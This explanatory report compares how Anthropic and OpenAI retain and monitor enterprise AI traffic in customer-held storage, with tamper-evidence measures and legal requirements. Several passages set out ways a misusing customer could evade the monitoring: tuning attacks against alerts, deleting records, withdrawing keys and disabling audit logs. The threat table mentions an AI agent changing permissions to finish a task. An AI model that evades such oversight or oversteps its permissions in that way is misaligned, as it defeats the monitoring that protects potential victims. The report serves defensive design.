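| Does Anthropic receive the text? | Yes | No | Unclear |

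The last entry is unclear because the two companies' statements conflict. Google Cloud tells customers they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic states that data retained on Google's platform stays in Google's cloud. Google may not have updated its instructions after a change like the one at AWS. A customer with confidentiality duties should still get an answer in writing.

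An organisation that has zero data retention (ZDR) and buys directly from Anthropic can limit how much of its data falls under the default rule. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains how to enable 30-day retention for one workspace, a separate area within a customer's account, while the others keep ZDR. A law firm could use Fable for its website code in one workspace and keep client work on older models in another.

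### The interim period

Many eligible customers have had neither EFS nor the default logging. The temporary ZDR that Anthropic offered in September now covers Fable 5.2, but Anthropic's policy limits this to a customer's "own internal business applications". Some companies that build products on Claude can offer this option to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

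Until 31 December 2026, monitoring of EFS-eligible customers on Bedrock depends on the classifiers that screen each request as it arrives. After that date, AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated analysis.

Nor can every organisation move. On the application page, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the company warns that completing the form doesn't guarantee access.

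### How long the customer must keep the records

In September, The Stack reported that customers could store the data "under their own retention policies". That sounds as though a bank could delete everything after a week, before the weak signals in the earlier worked example could add up.

The current policies suggest otherwise. Anthropic sets a 30-day minimum "by default" for the Fable and Mythos models, and its API documentation applies the requirement on every platform that offers them. AWS's plan for EFS-eligible customers after December also specifies up to 30 days, in the same passage that describes the option of using the customer's own storage.

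Neither *Covered Models* nor *API and data retention* states how long customers must keep records in their own storage, and the words "by default" allow for an exception. The most plausible reading is that customers must keep records for at least 30 days and may keep them longer under their own policies, which would make The Stack's description partly right. Anyone relying on the arrangement should have the minimum period written into the contract, because a customer who administers the storage can easily set a shorter one.

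### What Anthropic learns from an alert

On its own platform, Anthropic runs the software that creates each Safety Case, so its systems must process, at least briefly, the fact that a particular customer triggered a particular kind of alert. It is harder to establish what the company keeps afterwards. Anthropic wrote that flags go directly to the customer and that the process requires no human review by its employees. Neither statement rules out keeping a count of each customer's alerts or a record of how serious they were.

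Under ordinary ZDR, Anthropic keeps classifier results to enforce its usage policy. If it does the same with EFS, it could notice that one customer has received twenty serious alerts in a month, even though nobody at Anthropic could read the conversations. *API and data retention* doesn't specify whether Anthropic keeps classifier results under EFS.

On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider analyzes the stored records, so Anthropic may learn nothing from the analysis. In OpenAI's design, by contrast, OpenAI's software sends the company a narrow signal.

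An older exception, under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement", lets Anthropic keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag a chat or session. The clause mentions ZDR and arrangements for US health data but doesn't address EFS separately, so it is unclear whether it applies there. Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, which covers its coding tool Claude Code, contains a similar exception for policy violations.

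If the exception applies in full to EFS, Anthropic could keep the conversations that a bank most wants to hold itself. That would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise to keep no copies after transfer. The exception may cover only what the real-time classifiers flag before the text reaches the customer's storage, or Anthropic may have written it before EFS existed and not revised it. A broad exception would weaken the customer's privacy but give Anthropic evidence it could use to investigate misuse.

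### What happens if the software can't read the storage

A bank administrator might change a permission by mistake and leave Anthropic's software unable to open the records. Anthropic could then refuse further requests until the bank fixes the problem (failing closed) or keep answering without the extra monitoring (failing open).

Anthropic's API already rejects requests to Fable 5 from an organisation whose retention settings don't meet the requirement, and Bedrock has a similar check. But these checks only cover the settings, which can be correct even when the storage is unreadable. Neither *Covered Models* nor *API and data retention* gives a rule for that case.

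If the service stops whenever it can't store records, one mistaken permission could halt every Fable-based system at a bank, but if it keeps running, anyone who can change the permission, including a thief or a malicious employee, could turn off the second layer of monitoring. As a compromise, the developer could hold encrypted copies of new records for a short grace period, perhaps a few hours, and deliver them once the storage works again. This would be consistent with Anthropic's promise to keep no copies after transfer, because the records wouldn't have been transferred yet. Customers, and regulators who rely on the monitoring, should ask which rule applies before an outage happens.

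### The privacy objection

Some critics think EFS asks too much of customers. *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention*, by MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, says the catch is that companies store their own data "but Anthropic still reads it". This combines two complaints. The customer has to create a copy that ordinary ZDR would never have produced, and Anthropic's software has a standing right to read it.

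Anthropic replies that detecting misuse across sessions requires some stored record, and it denies that it adopted the retention rule to get training data. EFS keeps the record in the customer's account, under the customer's own keys if the customer prefers, and gives Anthropic's employees no access to it. Customers who object to any stored copy can keep using earlier Claude models with ordinary ZDR.

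This arrangement answers worries about training and Anthropic's staff better than it answers the complaint that a copy exists. A bank that used to leave no prompts with its AI supplier now has to guard a month of prompts, which could attract thieves or become evidence in a lawsuit. Calling the arrangement "zero data retention" obscures this burden. Anthropic explains in its documentation that "not stored" under EFS means not stored by Anthropic.

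The standing right to read adds less risk than it may seem to, because Anthropic's software already reads every prompt to answer it. But an intruder who gained control of the monitoring software's access could read weeks of a bank's conversations. Without that standing right, they could see only the requests passing through at the time. The bank could spot unusual use of its key in the audit log and withdraw the key, but only if someone was watching the log.

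## How OpenAI's Private Safety Processing handles the records

Suppose the same bank also buys access to OpenAI's models, with zero data retention (ZDR) and Private Safety Processing turned on. The engineer asks an OpenAI agent to repair the same failing payment service. OpenAI's software reads the agent's prompt, as Anthropic's did, but the bank will probably never store a monitoring record of the prompt, because OpenAI's system saves only some interactions.

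### From request to record

OpenAI's servers run the model and the classifiers that already screen each interaction under ZDR. According to Convective's summary of OpenAI's implementation guide, the system then records the interaction only if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. A classifier can refer an interaction without blocking it, so OpenAI could set a much lower threshold for saving a prompt than for refusing to answer it.

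The system encrypts each selected prompt and response and writes them to the bank's own storage on Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure, with a 30-day expiry. The bank must make sure its storage account's lifecycle rules, which automatically delete files at a set age, don't delete these records early. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where each record is stored, but no copy of the text.

OpenAI confirms in its data controls documentation that customers must configure storage they control and meet further technical and operational requirements. It also gives the selection rule as "flagged content and a sample of requests", but for a related arrangement in which OpenAI stores the records. A month before the rollout, Сизов (2026) gave a slightly different account in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів*, in which an automated agent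 watches for abuse and, once triggered, records interactions and analyses them across sessions. This could mean that one flag causes everything an account does afterwards to be recorded, which would save more evidence than keeping only the flagged interactions. Convective's account is the better one to plan around because it is later and draws on the guide itself.

The index lets OpenAI's software find related records and read them together. It must at least show which customer a record belongs to and where it is, so OpenAI could count a customer's referrals even if it could no longer open the records. In *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, published before the rollout, DeepLearning.AI complained that neither company had disclosed what it counts as unsafe. This matters more to OpenAI's customers now that a classifier decides what gets written down.

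As with EFS, some features aren't covered. OpenAI's batch service and file storage aren't eligible for ZDR and may keep data until the customer deletes it. Even eligible features store some data briefly. A cache on OpenAI's machines can hold an encrypted, processed form of a prompt for up to 24 hours, and a request that runs in the background stays on disk for about ten minutes. The bank can also choose different settings for each project, including turning ZDR off, so an auditor has to check every project and can't rely on the organisation-wide setting.

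### Who can decrypt a record

OpenAI's general scheme for customer-managed keys shows how software can read a record that the company's staff can't. The customer creates a master key in its own cloud account. OpenAI encrypts the data with a second key and stores that key beside the data, encrypted with the master key. To read the data, OpenAI's software must have the customer's key service decrypt the second key. According to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, OpenAI never sees the master key.

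OpenAI wrote that description for data on its own servers, and Private Safety Processing may differ in the details. But under any such scheme, the software holds a working key while it reads the text. Whether employees can get access at that moment depends on who can change the software or inspect its memory. Remote attestation could help an outsider check this.

Convective adds that when a customer turns on its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record. This implies that OpenAI's key is enough when the customer hasn't turned on its own. If a bank skipped this step, OpenAI's systems could decrypt its stored records without the bank's approval for as long as they had access to the storage.

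It may also mean that opening a record takes both keys. If so, the bank couldn't read the records in its own account without OpenAI's help. OpenAI told customers in August that they could investigate alerts "using information available in their own systems", which might mean the ordinary logs of the bank's applications. A bank that keeps no such logs, perhaps for the same confidentiality reasons it chose ZDR, could receive an alert about a conversation that none of its staff can read. Its security team should try to open a test record before the first real alert arrives.

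### What happens after an alert

When the software finds a worrying pattern, the bank receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only a category and a severity. If the engineer's agent probed other companies' networks, for example, OpenAI might learn that the bank had a serious cybersecurity alert, but not which networks the agent probed.

OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the customer. This is the clearest advantage over Anthropic's design, in which the alert goes to the customer and Anthropic hasn't made clear what it keeps. The difference matters most when the customer itself is misusing the AI, because OpenAI would still see that a front company had, say, six severe alerts in a week, even if the company ignored them.

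But the front company gets the full alerts and could use them to learn what the detector catches. It could run a small part of an attack, see whether an alert arrives, and change its approach until none does. A developer could make this harder by delaying some alerts or leaving out detail, but either change would also make the alerts less useful to an honest bank when a thief is using its account.

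OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how enforcement worked for GPT-5, an older model. If an organisation repeatedly reached a high risk threshold, OpenAI returned an error and sent a warning email. If the requests continued past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation lost access to the model. A week gives an honest company time to find the cause, but is too long when an agent can complete an attack in minutes. OpenAI may well act faster on a severe alert from Private Safety Processing.

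Customers can attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that shows which of their users sent it. OpenAI can then block that user without cutting off the rest of the company. This would work well against one malicious employee at a bank, but it would do little against a malicious organisation, which assigns the codes itself and could give a blocked user a new one.

OpenAI's staff don't see the text even when the software flags it, so the customer has to start any appeal. The bank can look into the alert and choose whether to send OpenAI the conversations that would explain it. Sending them is voluntary, but if the bank's payment service depends on the model, it may have to choose between disclosing confidential code and leaving the service down. A law firm may not be allowed to disclose its evidence at all if that evidence is a client's privileged material.

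Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk on this kind of architecture, Tetali listed appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges.

### OpenAI's other retention arrangements

Private Safety Processing is one of several arrangements, and OpenAI can move a customer from one to another.

| Arrangement | Text kept for monitoring | Can OpenAI's staff review it? | Who chooses it |
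|---|---|---|---|
| Default logging | Prompts and responses, on OpenAI's servers | Yes | Applies unless OpenAI approves another |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None, except images and files in rare cases | Only those exceptions | Customer, with OpenAI's approval |
| ZDR | None, with the same exceptions | Only those exceptions | Customer, with OpenAI's approval |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Selected interactions, in the customer's storage | No, with the same exceptions | Customer, if it meets the requirements |
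| Private Retention | Flagged content and a sample, on OpenAI's servers | Only if the law requires it, plus flagged images | OpenAI, with written notice |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag, which OpenAI may keep | Yes | OpenAI, with written notice |

Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR treat the safety logs the same way. They differ in how they handle application state, which is the data a feature saves in order to work, such as a conversation the user can resume later. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, the bank can still use features that save this data, but ZDR switches off storage in the main text interfaces even if the bank's software requests it.

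Under both arrangements, OpenAI promises to exclude only customer content from its logs, so it can apparently keep a classifier score for each request after the text is gone. In both cases, customers also become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

Under Private Retention (formerly Eyes Off), OpenAI stores the records on its own servers. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a particular customer for particular models after notifying the customer in writing. It names no event that must happen first. After the withdrawal, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI could use the right to withdraw these controls to require monitoring of a powerful new model when customers can't or won't set up their own storage.

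It is unclear who holds the encryption keys to those logs. In August OpenAI said it was developing an option to store records on its own infrastructure under customer-controlled keys. Private Retention may be that option, but in describing it OpenAI says only that the logs are encrypted. The exception for legally required review suggests that OpenAI can make the text readable in some circumstances, perhaps by asking the customer to unlock it.

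In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recounts that OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. OpenAI couldn't say the same about a customer on Private Retention. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed whether a court in a lawsuit against the AI company could reach records in a customer's own storage.

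Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for severe risks, brings back human review. OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. For the customers who worry OpenAI most, this restores much of its ability to confirm misuse.

OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing before using Safety Retention, so a malicious organisation learns that staff may soon read its flagged prompts and can stop or move to another supplier. Safety Retention also appears to apply only to later use of the models, so it can't recover the conversations that raised the suspicion. It works better for investigating an honest but careless company, or one with an unidentified thief using its account, than a deliberate attacker. Against an attacker, OpenAI may do better to suspend access based on the alerts.

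Both kinds of retention also support fewer features than ZDR. They cover the main text interfaces, but ZDR also covers others, such as those for embeddings and live voice. Customers who lose ZDR on a model should check what happens to each feature they use.

### Suspected child sexual abuse images

Private Safety Processing doesn't change the legal exception for images. OpenAI scans images and files when a user submits them. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review. This applies under Modified Abuse Monitoring, ZDR and Private Retention. A person has to look at the image to separate real cases from the classifier's mistakes.

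Those mistakes can expose confidential material. For example, a children's hospital might submit a clinical photograph for help with a diagnosis. If the classifier flagged it, an OpenAI reviewer could see the patient's image despite the hospital's ZDR agreement. The exception applies to the image and doesn't give reviewers a general right to read the hospital's other prompts. Any customer that handles pictures of children should still tell its privacy staff about the exception, because customer-held storage and customer-managed keys won't prevent this review.

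### What selective recording loses and what it spares

EFS stores all of the customer's Fable and Mythos traffic, while OpenAI's system stores only a selection. How much evidence is lost depends on the referral and sampling rates. OpenAI's data-controls documentation gives neither rate, so the figures below are illustrative.

In the earlier example, 3% of a misuser's requests look suspicious, against 2% of everyone else's. If the classifier refers all of these and the sampling policy saves 1% of the rest, the bank stores about 3% of its ordinary traffic. At a million requests a day, the volume used in the storage estimate for EFS, that is about 45 gigabytes over 30 days instead of 1.5 terabytes.

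Adding up weak signals would still work fairly well. A misuser who sends 2,000 requests in a month would leave about 79 records, including all 60 suspicious ones. For the harmless-looking requests, the calculation requires only a count, which OpenAI can apparently keep from its classifier outputs.

Attacks made of innocent-looking steps are much harder to recover. Houze's two questions, for example, are about a software weakness and then remote access. If the classifier classifies both as ordinary, each has only the 1% sampling chance of being stored, and the chance that both are stored is 1 in 10,000. If the classifier referred half of such questions, that chance would rise to about a quarter. At the same referral rate, an attack in five separate steps would be stored in full only about 3% of the time.

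These figures treat every request as a separate piece of text, which is too pessimistic for agents. Because ZDR prevents OpenAI from storing the conversation between requests, an agent normally resends the earlier messages and tool results with each request. A record from late in a session can therefore contain most of what came before it. Even if the classifier classifies every request as ordinary, a session of 100 requests would leave at least one record about 63% of the time, although that record might come from early in the session, before the worst requests.

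The loss is concentrated in attacks that use many short sessions. The 2025 espionage group worked this way, giving small technical tasks to separate copies of Claude. Unless the classifier can recognise the individual tasks as worth saving, selective recording is weakest against the kind of attacker that developers cite to justify analysis across sessions.

A better selection rule could recover some of this. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues had their detector keep each user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, even if the scores were low. A quota like this for each account would always keep the most suspicious requests of an attacker who stays just below a fixed threshold, which would discard them all. Azarafrooz's small test, in which 50 well-chosen fragments worked better than the complete log, suggests that automated detection may lose little if the selection is good.

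The damage to later searches for newly discovered kinds of misuse is harder to repair, because the old classifier's results determined which conversations were kept. Conversations it missed remain only if they were randomly sampled. With a 1% sample, a campaign of 300 unrecognised requests would leave at least one record about 95% of the time, compared with 18% for a campaign of 20. Random sampling is therefore useful for discovering large new operations, but it is unreliable for finding small ones or identifying all the victims.

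Anyone investigating a case would also find gaps in the records. Gogia, the Greyhound Research analyst, told CBINEWS that the system detects abuse while preserving privacy but does not give the enterprise a forensic record, and that OpenAI had never claimed it did. A company that needs a full account of what its agents did would need to keep its own logs.

In exchange, selective recording spares the customer most of the burden of storing prompts. The bank in this example never writes 97% of its prompts to the monitoring store, so it has less to guard, pay for or hand over in a lawsuit. But the text it does save is unusually sensitive, because classifiers that look for cyberattacks will often flag the bank's own security work. A thief who could decrypt the store might find mostly descriptions of the bank's weaknesses. A security company might store nearly all of its prompts.

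### The two systems compared

This table covers customers who buy directly from the developer and hold the records themselves.

| | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions recorded | All Fable and Mythos traffic | Those a classifier refers, plus a sample |
| Where | The customer's Amazon or Google account | The customer's Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure storage |
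| How long | Apparently at least 30 days | 30 days, which the customer must not shorten |
| Whose keys | The customer's, if it turns them on | OpenAI's, plus the customer's if it turns them on |
| Who runs detection | Anthropic's software | OpenAI's software |
| Who receives alerts | The customer, as a Safety Case without conversation text | The customer in full, and OpenAI in reduced form |
| What the developer's staff can see | No text under fully automated review, and unclear whether they see alert counts | Alert category and severity, but no text |
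| When staff may see more | The customer leaves human review on or shares text, and possibly when an older two-year exception for flagged content applies | The customer shares text, a classifier flags a possible child abuse image, or OpenAI moves the customer to Safety Retention |

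## Checking that the records are complete, unaltered and readable

Under both systems, the evidence about a bank's use of AI is in a cloud account that the bank's administrators run. If somebody deletes the twenty conversations that show misuse, the developer's software can analyse everything that remains and find nothing wrong. The developer therefore needs its own way of knowing which records should be there.

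### What someone in control of the account could do

The bank's cloud administrators can usually read, change or delete monitoring records like any other files in the account. An intruder who takes over an administrator's login can do the same, as can an AI agent running with an administrator's permissions. A stolen API key lets a thief use the model but not open the bank's storage.

| Action | Who is most likely to do it | How it would show |
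|---|---|---|
| Delete chosen records | A malicious employee hiding their own conversations, or a thief who has also got into the storage account | The developer has a note of records that are no longer in storage |
| Shorten the retention period | An organisation that is misusing the model and can call the change routine housekeeping | The oldest record is less than 30 days old |
| Alter records | A malicious employee who wants to blame someone else or avoid leaving a gap | The record no longer matches the fingerprint taken when it was written |
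| Withdraw the key | An organisation that is misusing the model, perhaps after an alert | Every decryption fails at once |
| Block reading | An AI agent that changes permissions to finish a task, or a thief | Reads fail although the key still works |
| Stop new records arriving | A thief, or an employee about to misuse the model | The developer's attempts to write records fail |

Pogorelec reports that customers also configure the audit logging for their storage. An administrator who deletes records may therefore be able to switch off the log that would show the deletion. A bank can guard against this by sending the log to a separate account with different administrators.

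Many gaps will have innocent causes. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined J.P. Morgan Securities $4 million for deleting about 47 million emails and other messages, many of which the law required it to keep. Staff were trying to delete much older material and believed a retention setting protected the recent messages, but an outside archiving company had failed to apply it to some of them.

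The pattern of missing records can help an investigator tell a mistake from concealment. A wrong setting tends to remove everything from a particular period or folder, while someone hiding misuse has more reason to remove only a few related conversations.

### Control of the storage and control of the key

An administrator who controls the storage can delete a single record. Withdrawing a master key usually makes all the records unreadable at once, which does more damage but is far easier to notice.

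This makes one of OpenAI's alternatives attractive to the developer. In that arrangement, OpenAI provides the storage and the customer controls the encryption keys, which OpenAI's staff don't have. A customer could still stop the monitoring but couldn't remove twenty conversations unnoticed. However, many regulated customers want to control the storage as well as the keys.

For the "Cyber Permissive" version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, Google Cloud keeps logs inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days. It doesn't encrypt them with the customer's keys, so the customer can't disable monitoring by withdrawing a key. Google doesn't say whether the customer's administrators can delete the logs. The 30 days is also a maximum, so records may not last that long.

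In OpenAI's general scheme, a customer that does control the master key gives OpenAI permission only to encrypt and decrypt with it. The customer can withdraw access by disabling the key, removing the permission or no longer recognising OpenAI's identity. Some customers keep the master key in an external system that their cloud provider has to contact whenever the key is used, and OpenAI can't see that step. When decryption fails, OpenAI may be unable to tell whether the customer withdrew the key or the external system crashed.

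Disabling a key is reversible, but destroying it makes every record that depends on it permanently unreadable. Amazon's key service waits 7 to 30 days before destroying a key, so the developer has time to object if the developer's software checks the key's status every day.

A customer can also have a good reason to withdraw a key, such as an intruder in the monitoring software. A sensible arrangement would let the customer withdraw the key immediately, and would then suspend the customer's use of the models that require monitoring until someone restores access.

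### Keeping an independent list of the records

The safest way to create the records is for the developer's servers to write them, since those servers handle every prompt anyway. If the bank's own software did the logging, it could leave something out and nobody at the developer would know. On Amazon Bedrock, the cloud provider would have to play this part. The process could work like this:

1. When the model has answered, the server gives the interaction a serial number.
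2. It calculates a cryptographic hash of the record, which serves as a fingerprint.
3. It encrypts the record and writes it to the customer's storage, using credentials that can add files but can't change or delete them.
4. Once the storage confirms that it has the file, the server enters the serial number, time, location and hash in an index that the developer keeps.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If a record's hash differs from the one in the index, the record has changed.

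The index is small. For a company that sends a million requests a day, 30 days of entries at 100 bytes each would take up 3 gigabytes, compared with 1.5 terabytes for the records in the earlier example. The developer can also check the records against billing data. Under EFS, which stores all Fable and Mythos traffic, the number of records should match the number of requests billed. This doesn't work for OpenAI's system, which stores only a selection of traffic.

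OpenAI already keeps an index, but Convective's summary of OpenAI's guide mentions only a reference to where each record is stored, not a hash. An index without hashes would reveal a deleted record but not an altered one. OpenAI's encryption may reveal alterations, because common methods make decryption fail if anyone has changed the file. Even then, someone could replace an incriminating record with a copy of a harmless one unless the encryption also ties each file to its serial number.

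An index of hashes can let someone confirm a guess about what a record contains. If a developer's employee suspected that a bank's prompt was a particular short sentence, they could hash the sentence and look for a match. The server can prevent this by adding a long random value to each record before hashing it and storing that value only inside the encrypted record. Once the record expires, the hash left in the index can't be used to test guesses.

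The index may also be stored in a different country from the text. OpenAI's data residency controls let a customer choose the region where its content is stored, but they don't cover "system data", which includes metadata that contains no customer content. An index would probably count as system data, so a European bank should ask where the developer keeps the index.

### How a hash tree works

An index that only the developer controls protects the developer better than the customer. In a dispute, the bank might suspect the developer of adding an entry for a conversation that never happened. A hash tree prevents this by combining all the hashes into one, called the root, which both sides can save when it is created.

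For example, four records might have the hashes 3f, a8, 51 and c0. (These are invented, and real hashes are much longer.) The software joins 3f and a8 and hashes the result to get 9d. It does the same with 51 and c0 to get 27. It then joins 9d and 27 and hashes the result to get the root, e4. The developer sends e4 to the bank and to an independent timestamping service.

To check a month later whether record 3 is genuine, an auditor needs only the record itself, the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2.

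| Step | Record 3 is untouched | Someone has changed record 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash record 3 | 51 | b6 |
| Join with c0, from record 4, and hash | 27 | 74 |
| Join 9d, from records 1 and 2, with the result and hash | e4 | 1a |
| Compare with the saved root, e4 | Match | No match |

The auditor doesn't need to see the text of the other three records. Even with a million records, the auditor would need only 20 extra hashes (640 bytes), because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Web browsers use the same technique to check public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

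Building a separate tree for each day lets the developer discard a whole tree once that day's records have expired. Either side can keep the hashes used to build each tree, but a developer that keeps only the root needs the customer's help to identify a missing record. The developer should therefore keep the full index too.

A tree can be used to check only the records that went into it. If the developer's software skipped a conversation, the tree would still be consistent, so someone has to check the software as well, for example through remote attestation.

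### Random checks miss small gaps

Suppose the index lists a million records and the developer's software tries to read 3,000 of them at random. If 1 record in 1,000 is missing, the chance that all 3,000 reads succeed is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing record.

If a malicious employee deleted only the 20 records that show what they did, the same 3,000 reads would have about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the deletions. Reaching 95% would take about 139,000 reads. Random reads are therefore a poor way to catch someone who deletes only a few records, though they work well for finding a broken system.

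A full comparison with the index finds all 20. The software only has to list the files in storage and look for missing serial numbers, without reading any text. Amazon's S3 service returns up to 1,000 file names per request, so listing a million takes about 1,000 requests, which a developer could easily make every day.

A file can have the right name but the wrong contents, so a full comparison should check hashes as well as names. Some cloud storage services can calculate and report a file's hash, so the developer can check a million records without downloading 50 gigabytes of text. The developer then has to trust the cloud provider's calculation, but not the customer's.

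Test reads are still useful because they check every step needed to read the logs, including the permissions, the key and the decryption. They should use the same credentials as the real analysis and come at unpredictable times. Otherwise, an administrator could let the tests through and block everything else.

The monitoring software can do much of this testing during its normal work. EFS already analyses a rolling window of all the customer's stored traffic, so its software could compare each record with an index as it reads. Anthropic hasn't specified in its retention documentation whether the software does this.

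The customer can check whether the monitoring is still running by using the log of key operations described in Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* If a bank's log shows no key operations for a whole day on which its staff used the model, the monitoring has probably stopped. A bank that relies on the monitoring to catch stolen credentials should set up an automatic warning for such gaps.

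### Preventing loss

None of these checks can recover a record. A hash can prove that the bank's storage no longer has the conversation the developer saved there on 3 November, but it can't show what the conversation contained.

Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. S3 offers this in two modes. In "governance" mode, people with a special permission can override the lock, so it protects against accidents more than against a malicious administrator. In "compliance" mode, nobody in the customer's organisation, including the account's most powerful user, can remove or shorten the lock, although the customer can still lengthen it.

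The developer's software should set the lock on each record when writing it. If the software relies on the storage account's default setting, an administrator can change that default and leave all later records unprotected.

Even with a lock in compliance mode, the customer can close its whole cloud account. It can also withdraw the encryption key, which leaves files that nobody can delete or read. Locks also delay legitimate deletion. If a client asks a European bank to erase personal data, the bank generally has a month to respond, so a 30-day lock causes little trouble. A longer lock during an investigation would need a legal justification.

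A minimum retention rule should cover the detection window plus the time needed for an investigation. A 40-day lock would have been long enough for the ten-day investigation in the earlier example. Alternatively, the software could lock every record for 30 days and extend the lock on an account's records whenever it creates an alert about that account. This would keep much less text past 30 days.

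The extension has to take effect before the alert goes out, because in both systems the alert goes to the customer, and the person who reads it may be the one misusing the model. If the developer waits for the customer to preserve the records, it gives that person a warning and time to act on it.

Missing records can be recovered only from a second copy. That copy would have to be in an account with different administrators. The account could be at an independent company, with the copy encrypted so that the company couldn't read it. Customers who chose their own storage to avoid adding another data vendor will dislike this. A compromise is to copy only the records that triggered an alert.

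| Measure | Prevents loss | Reveals loss | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer writes the records | Stops the customer's software leaving anything out | Failed writes | Anything that happens to the record later |
| Index of serial numbers | No | Missing records | Altered records |
| Hashes and hash tree | No | Altered records, and missing ones if the developer keeps the list | Conversations that the software never recorded |
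| Write-once storage | Stops deletion and alteration | No | Key withdrawal, blocked reading and closure of the account |
| Minimum retention rule | Stops routine deletion from happening too early | No | An administrator who can change the rule |
| Random test reads | No | Broken permissions or keys, and large gaps | A few chosen records |
| Second copy | Allows recovery | Differences between the copies | Someone who controls both accounts |

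For a customer that keeps records for 30 days, I would first put in place write-once storage and a daily comparison of the records with the index. Both are cheap, and together they deal with a malicious employee deleting a few conversations, which random reads usually miss.

### Suspending the service or carrying on

When something does go wrong, the developer has to decide whether to keep serving the customer. The right answer depends on what has failed.

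If the storage isn't accepting new records, the developer can hold encrypted copies in a queue for a few hours, as suggested earlier for EFS. Six hours of records from a company that sends a million requests a day would take up about 12.5 gigabytes, which a developer can easily store. If the storage starts working again within that time, no records are lost. If it doesn't, the developer should suspend the service and keep the queue until a fixed deadline, so that a thief can't erase the evidence by leaving the storage broken.

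A queue doesn't help if the software can't read older records. Classifiers still screen each new request, but the developer can't connect it with earlier activity. A short outage is tolerable for an established customer, but the developer should limit the total hours of failure in a month as well as the length of each failure. Otherwise, an administrator could block reading for five hours every night.

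During a suspension, the bank could keep its payment service running by switching its software to an older Claude model until someone repairs the storage, because Anthropic's 30-day requirement covers only the Fable and Mythos models. The older model might do the job less well. Banks should test this switch in advance.

Missing records need a different response, since suspending the service can't restore them. The developer should ask for an explanation and treat a suspicious gap as an alert. The gap is fairly strong evidence of concealment if the 20 missing records all came from one employee's account and that account had high classifier scores, but probably not if a faulty script deleted all of Tuesday's records.

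Switching to customer-held storage can also create a gap in the records that the developer's software searches. According to Anthropic, EFS applies only once a customer's setup has taken effect, so earlier records may be stored elsewhere. For the first 30 days after the switch, the software would need to search both places.

### What the law requires of firms that keep their own records

Financial regulators have long relied on evidence stored by the firms they regulate. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires US broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or themselves, to keep many of their records for three or six years. The SEC adopted the current rules on electronic storage in October 2022, and broker-dealers have had to comply since 3 May 2023.

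A broker-dealer can protect records against tampering either with write-once storage, which was the only option before the 2022 change, or with a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The firm must be able to re-create the original record from the audit trail, so a list of hashes wouldn't satisfy the rule. The firm's system must also automatically verify that it is storing records completely and accurately, and the firm needs a backup or other redundancy.

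The rule also requires either a senior executive or an outside party to have independent access to the electronic records and to sign an undertaking to give them to regulators if the firm doesn't. An AI developer could similarly ask the customer to name someone who can unlock the evidence for an authorised investigation and who isn't on the team that uses the model. At a small company that person might be the suspect, so an outside party would be better.

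The comparison is limited because the SEC can examine and fine a broker-dealer, while a developer can only enforce its contract or cut off service. Even with its powers, the SEC didn't recover J.P. Morgan's messages. Since 2021 it has also penalised more than 100 firms whose staff discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps, which kept the messages out of the official archive. Write-once storage protects only the records that reach it, and an employee who uses a personal AI account leaves nothing in the bank's monitoring store.

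The EU AI Act has weaker requirements for protecting logs but makes organisations keep them for longer than 30 days. High-risk AI systems, such as those that assess whether people qualify for a loan, must record events automatically. Organisations that provide or use these systems must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records financial services law already requires.

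These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as lending and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The phrase "under their control" makes it more likely that the bank is responsible for keeping the logs once they move from the developer's servers to the bank's account. But the Act's duty covers records of events that help people trace risks and monitor the system. It doesn't require a full copy of every prompt, and the log-keeping articles don't require write-once storage or hashes. Also, a coding agent that repairs a payment service wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

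A bank could therefore comply fully with the AI Act and still have records useless for detecting misuse. It could also meet a developer's 30-day requirement and still delete logs that the Act requires it to keep for six months. The bank should work out the two retention periods separately and keep the full text for longer only where it has a reason to.

### Terms to put in the contract

The periods below are suggestions for a 30-day detection window.

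- The developer or cloud provider writes the records. The contract names the models covered and says whether the system stores all interactions or a selection.
- Each record stays locked for at least 30 days from the time of writing, and no administrator can shorten the lock.
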